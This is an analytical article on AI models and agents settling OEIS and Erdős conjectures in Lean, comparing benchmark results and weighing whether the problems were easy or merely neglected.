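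These results are quickly becoming outdated. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Moalla and colleagues also reported in October that their agent had proved OEIS statements on A108081, A211417 and A022030. The one on A211417 is a supercongruence, not the divisibility by 30n − 1 that Claude had proved. If models can now solve a sizeable part of the Erdős benchmark, whose problems were chosen for their difficulty, the newest ones would probably settle well over 160 of the 492 conjectures.

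Measuring that fairly will be harder than it was in August. DeepMind released its proofs in May 2026, and by late October Epoch AI had evaluated at least one model with a training cutoff in June, so that model's training data could include some of the answers. Adamczewski suggests leaving out every conjecture settled before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. Once the August results enter the training data too, only 290 to 332 of the 492 statements would remain. Earlier models had failed to settle these, so a score on them could not be compared directly with the 30 percent on the full set.

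## Why sequence conjectures suit automated proof

A simple loop around a general-purpose model settled 30 percent of the 492 statements, so AlphaProof and evolutionary search can't be the main reason these conjectures were settled. Part of the reason may be that they are short, mostly concern whole numbers, and involve sequences whose terms a computer can calculate. The rival explanation is that hardly anyone had tried to prove them. Erdős problems are a useful comparison because many are just as easy to state but have had far more readers.

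### Short statements about whole numbers

Adamczewski expects relatively few translation errors in conjectures about integer sequences, because most involve only integers and elementary operations. A 1974 conjecture by Robin Hartshorne is easier to mistranslate. The conjecture is that on a projective space of dimension 7 or more, every vector bundle of rank 2 splits into two simpler ones. The Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* takes only a few lines, but they rely on definitions of projective space, vector bundles, rank and splitting, and a mistake in any of these would change the conjecture. Cloitre's formula for A051293, by contrast, needs little more than finite sets, sums, divisibility and a limit.

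The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it. The closest thing to a baseline is an audit of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, mostly solved problems and tests of definitions, which found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Seven of these were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were unprovable as written, and three were too weak. Only three of the 100 settled conjectures in Adamczewski's appendix have known faults, but nobody has audited that list in the same way, and it leaves out the easiest results, where faults are most likely.

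The definition of a whole-number sequence can also involve much more than whole numbers, as in the faulty statement about pentagrams. Another example is A365179. Its terms are powers of primes, but Jianing Song's 2023 conjecture about them concerns automorphisms of finite groups, which are rearrangements of a group's elements that preserve its multiplication. One case of the conjecture is that every group with exactly 2,187 automorphisms has 729 elements. A Claude model constructed a group with 729 elements and 2,187 automorphisms, then combined it with the two-element group. This doubles the number of elements to 1,458 without adding any automorphisms, so the conjecture is false.

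### What Mathlib already contains

Mathlib defines finite groups and their automorphisms, so Song's conjecture was easy to state. But a proof also needs theorems, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may find a correct argument that uses a standard result missing from Mathlib. The model then has to prove that result in Lean too, which may take more work than the argument itself.

DeepMind's two written-out proofs needed only textbook tools, but an elementary statement doesn't guarantee this, as the proof of Meissner's bound on A048153 showed.

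OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of how much Mathlib matters. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics, 42 percent of them with a complete Lean proof. The model evidently did not need Lean to produce results in many areas. Some Lean proofs may be missing because of gaps in Mathlib or because of the effort needed to write them.

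Number theory, combinatorics and graph theory have also been more accessible to language models than other areas, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Most OEIS conjectures are in number theory or combinatorics, so they would probably have suited these models even without Mathlib.

### Terms that a computer can calculate

Because a sequence's terms can be computed, it is possible to test a definition before the search and to refute a false conjecture during it. In A263001, a(n) is the number of ways to write n as π(k(k+1)) + π(m(m+1)/2) with k and m positive, where π(x) is the number of primes up to x. Sun conjectured in 2015 that 1, 4 and 6 are the only numbers with exactly one such representation. But 51,156 also has only one, with k = 16 and m = 1,119. The two prime counts grow with k and m, so checking k up to 791 and m up to 1,119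 is enough for the disproof.

If this advantage is large, disproofs should be common among the settled OEIS conjectures. They make up about half of the conjectures that the three older models settled on OEIS Open Lite, but Leech and colleagues count counterexamples for only 21 percent of the problems in OpenAI's release. The share is similar, at 24 percent, in Adamczewski's appendix, which leaves out the results that took the least effort.

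Calculation helps much less when a conjecture is true. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without bringing a proof much closer. For a statement about infinitely many numbers, computed terms can suggest a pattern or show that a lemma is false, but the model still needs a general argument.

### Small lemmas, automatic checking and a large supply

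Many proofs about sequences break naturally into parts, but so do many proofs about other subjects. For Bala's conjecture on A228143, the powers of 2 and 3 could be handled separately. Tsoukalas and colleagues show that when Gemini split up the goal that AlphaProof could not prove on Erdős problem 125, one of the new lemmas was that some power of 3 is very close to some power of 4.

The hard part of a proof may be finding the lemmas it needs. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. This fits the failed Erdős searches, in which the agent often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma.

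Automatic checking also greatly reduces the reviewing needed for any problem stated in Lean. In the second round of First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished results from mathematicians' own research, thirty experts reviewed 39 proofs written in ordinary language, with two or three referees per proof. The three models that Adamczewski ran on all 492 OEIS statements produced about 380 accepted proofs and disproofs between them. At two referees each, those would have required about 760 reports, whereas with Lean people need to review only the statements.

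The checker also helps during the search. On 100 already solved or supporting statements from Formal Conjectures, Claude Sonnet 5 proved 28 percent in a single response and 59 percent when it could use Lean's tools over many turns. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 27 to 62 percent. Part of the gain may come from the extra turns, but an error message gives the model a specific problem to fix.

The OEIS also supplies many problems in a uniform format. DeepMind's corpus of 2,649 conjectures was about four times as large as the list of 652 open problems on Bloom's Erdős website in August 2026. A large supply lets a system with a low success rate produce many proofs, which helps explain the total of 44. It could have raised the success rate of 8.9 percent only by giving Gemini more promising conjectures to choose from.

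### The case that nobody had tried

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give the clearest version of the neglect explanation in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They used Gemini to screen 700 Erdős problems marked as open, and human experts then checked the promising answers. They addressed 13 problems, five with solutions that seemed new and eight with solutions already in the literature. (Quanta Magazine gives the split as four and nine.) Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

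The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include eight old solutions that the search found rather than produced, and nobody had separately checked that all 700 problems were open. Still, finding eight forgotten solutions is good evidence that the problems had been neglected.

Other early successes looked similar. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) calls several Erdős problems solved in January 2026 low-hanging fruit. One of them, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bloom likewise says many of the problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

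The same explanation fits Cloitre's conjecture, since an exact formula on the same OEIS page would have given a reader most of a proof.

The kind of statement must also matter, because neglect alone does not explain which conjectures were settled. Most of the 492 had probably received little attention, yet the general-purpose models settled only about a third of them. They proved many of Bala's divisibility conjectures but almost none of Sun's claims about sums of primes.

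Neglect probably made many problems accessible to the models of early 2026, but later models also solved some on which people had worked hard. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom describes this problem and two other Erdős problems solved by AI, numbers 146 and 183, as famous in their fields, with many earlier papers and partial results. In August, three researchers working with Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which had been the smallest open case since 2005. In November, according to Liu, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how regularly the primes are spaced.

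### Comparison with the Erdős problems

Erdős problem 1 shows that it is hard to judge a statement's difficulty from its form. Like Cloitre's conjecture, it is about sums of subsets of {1, ..., N}. The problem is to find how small the largest element of an n-element set can be if all the set's subsets have different sums. The powers of 2 work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

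Erdős posed the question in 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in 2026 by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. The disproof does not count towards the model's score on FrontierMath Erdős because the cheapest successful attempt cost $405, over the $300 limit.

These are the main results on the two kinds of problem:

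| Problems | How people or models chose them | System | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Gemini, partly for provability | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (8.9%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | The same set | GPT-5.5, up to $50 each | about 128 (26%) |
| 353 Erdős statements | All those available in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) |
| 68 Erdős conjectures | Bloom, for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra, up to $300 each | 2 (3%) |
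| 68 Erdős conjectures | The same set | Four other models, including GPT-5.5, up to $300 each | 0 for each model |

The nine in the third row are statements from only seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously solved. Of the other three, the agent proved two of the three parts of one, proved a variant of another, and gave an answer to the last that depends on the meaning of "density".

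Gemini's selection of the OEIS conjectures could explain why AlphaProof Nexus did better on them than on the Erdős problems. A newer model can't explain the difference, because the system used the same design on both.

Bloom's problems are clearly harder for GPT-5.5 than the OEIS conjectures. It settled about 26 percent of the conjectures but none of Bloom's 68 problems, despite having six times the budget for each of them. At a 26 percent success rate, its chance of failing on all 68 would have been roughly one in a billion. Repeated attempts suggest that Bloom's problems are harder for GPT-6 Astra too. With larger budgets and more than $220,000 of computing in total, it solved five of the 68. Another 172 completed attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, all failed.

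The comparison can't separate difficulty from attention. Bloom chose problems that looked difficult, and most had received a great deal of attention for decades. When problems get attention, people solve the easier ones and leave the harder ones open. An OEIS conjecture that no one has tried to prove may be easy or extremely hard.

The similar scores of 2.5 and 3 percent are hard to compare because GPT-6 Astra is newer than the model in AlphaProof Nexus and faced a harder selection of problems. The scores also reflect only one point in time. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark, but Epoch AI's page on the benchmark listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. OpenAI reported results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had tried, or 9 percent, which is close to DeepMind's rate on the OEIS. But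 it counts only 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

Adamczewski's data could support a better test within the OEIS. He recorded each conjecture's age and the number of references on its page, but his reported results compare models, budgets and agents and don't break down success by age or references. About 231 conjectures concern sequences with no outside references, and about 261 concern sequences with some. With an overall success rate of 30 percent, a gap of more than about eight percentage points between these groups would be hard to attribute to chance. The test would also have to compare similar kinds of conjecture, because Sun's large share could distort the result. Even then, references to a sequence would be only a rough measure of attention to the conjecture.

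### Limits of the format

Sun's versions of Goldbach's conjecture take one line to state but are at least as hard to prove as the original, which is not known to follow even from the Riemann hypothesis. A high success rate on other OEIS conjectures therefore gives little reason to expect progress on Sun's.

A model gets no credit on OEIS Open or FrontierMath Erdős for showing only that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, so the score can leave out the most useful thing the model finds. Reporting such implications separately, with Lean still checking them, would be a simple fix.

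Some conjectures may also be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning they are impossible to prove or disprove from those axioms. A failed search doesn't show whether a conjecture is independent or has a proof that is hard to find.

A proof can be accepted without being enlightening. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long and came with only a short explanatory note. Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts have not yet properly "digested" GPT-6 Astra's five solutions. For problem 1, Bloom found it more natural to recast the argument using lattices (regular grids of points). The current proof also does not show how large n must be before the maximum falls below a given fraction of 2ⁿ, although Bloom thinks a little more work would probably establish this.

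These limits matter more when a conjecture is meant to direct attention to something mathematicians don't understand than when people only want a problem settled.

### What a routine proof is worth

When Bloom started collecting Erdős problems, he hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems that showed the limits of current knowledge. Automated proof could do the same for the OEIS, where readers can seldom tell a hard conjecture from one that nobody has tried. If a capable model fails on a correctly stated conjecture after a serious search, that is at least some evidence of difficulty, which can help people choose what to work on.

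A routine proof can also establish more than the conjecture claimed. For A381358, Paul Hanna conjectured in 2025 that the n-th root of a(n) approaches a limit. Claude's proof also identifies the limit as the number λ between 1 and 2 for which λ⁴(λ − 1)³ = 1, or about 1.555. For A281267, Bala conjectured that a(npᵏ) and a(npᵏ⁻¹) differ by a multiple of p²ᵏ for every prime p ≥ 3. The proof shows that a still higher power of p divides the difference whenever p divides n.

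Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI can do it. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in his spare time, still enjoys working on them. He takes proofs that language models have found, figures out why they work, and writes simpler and more general versions.
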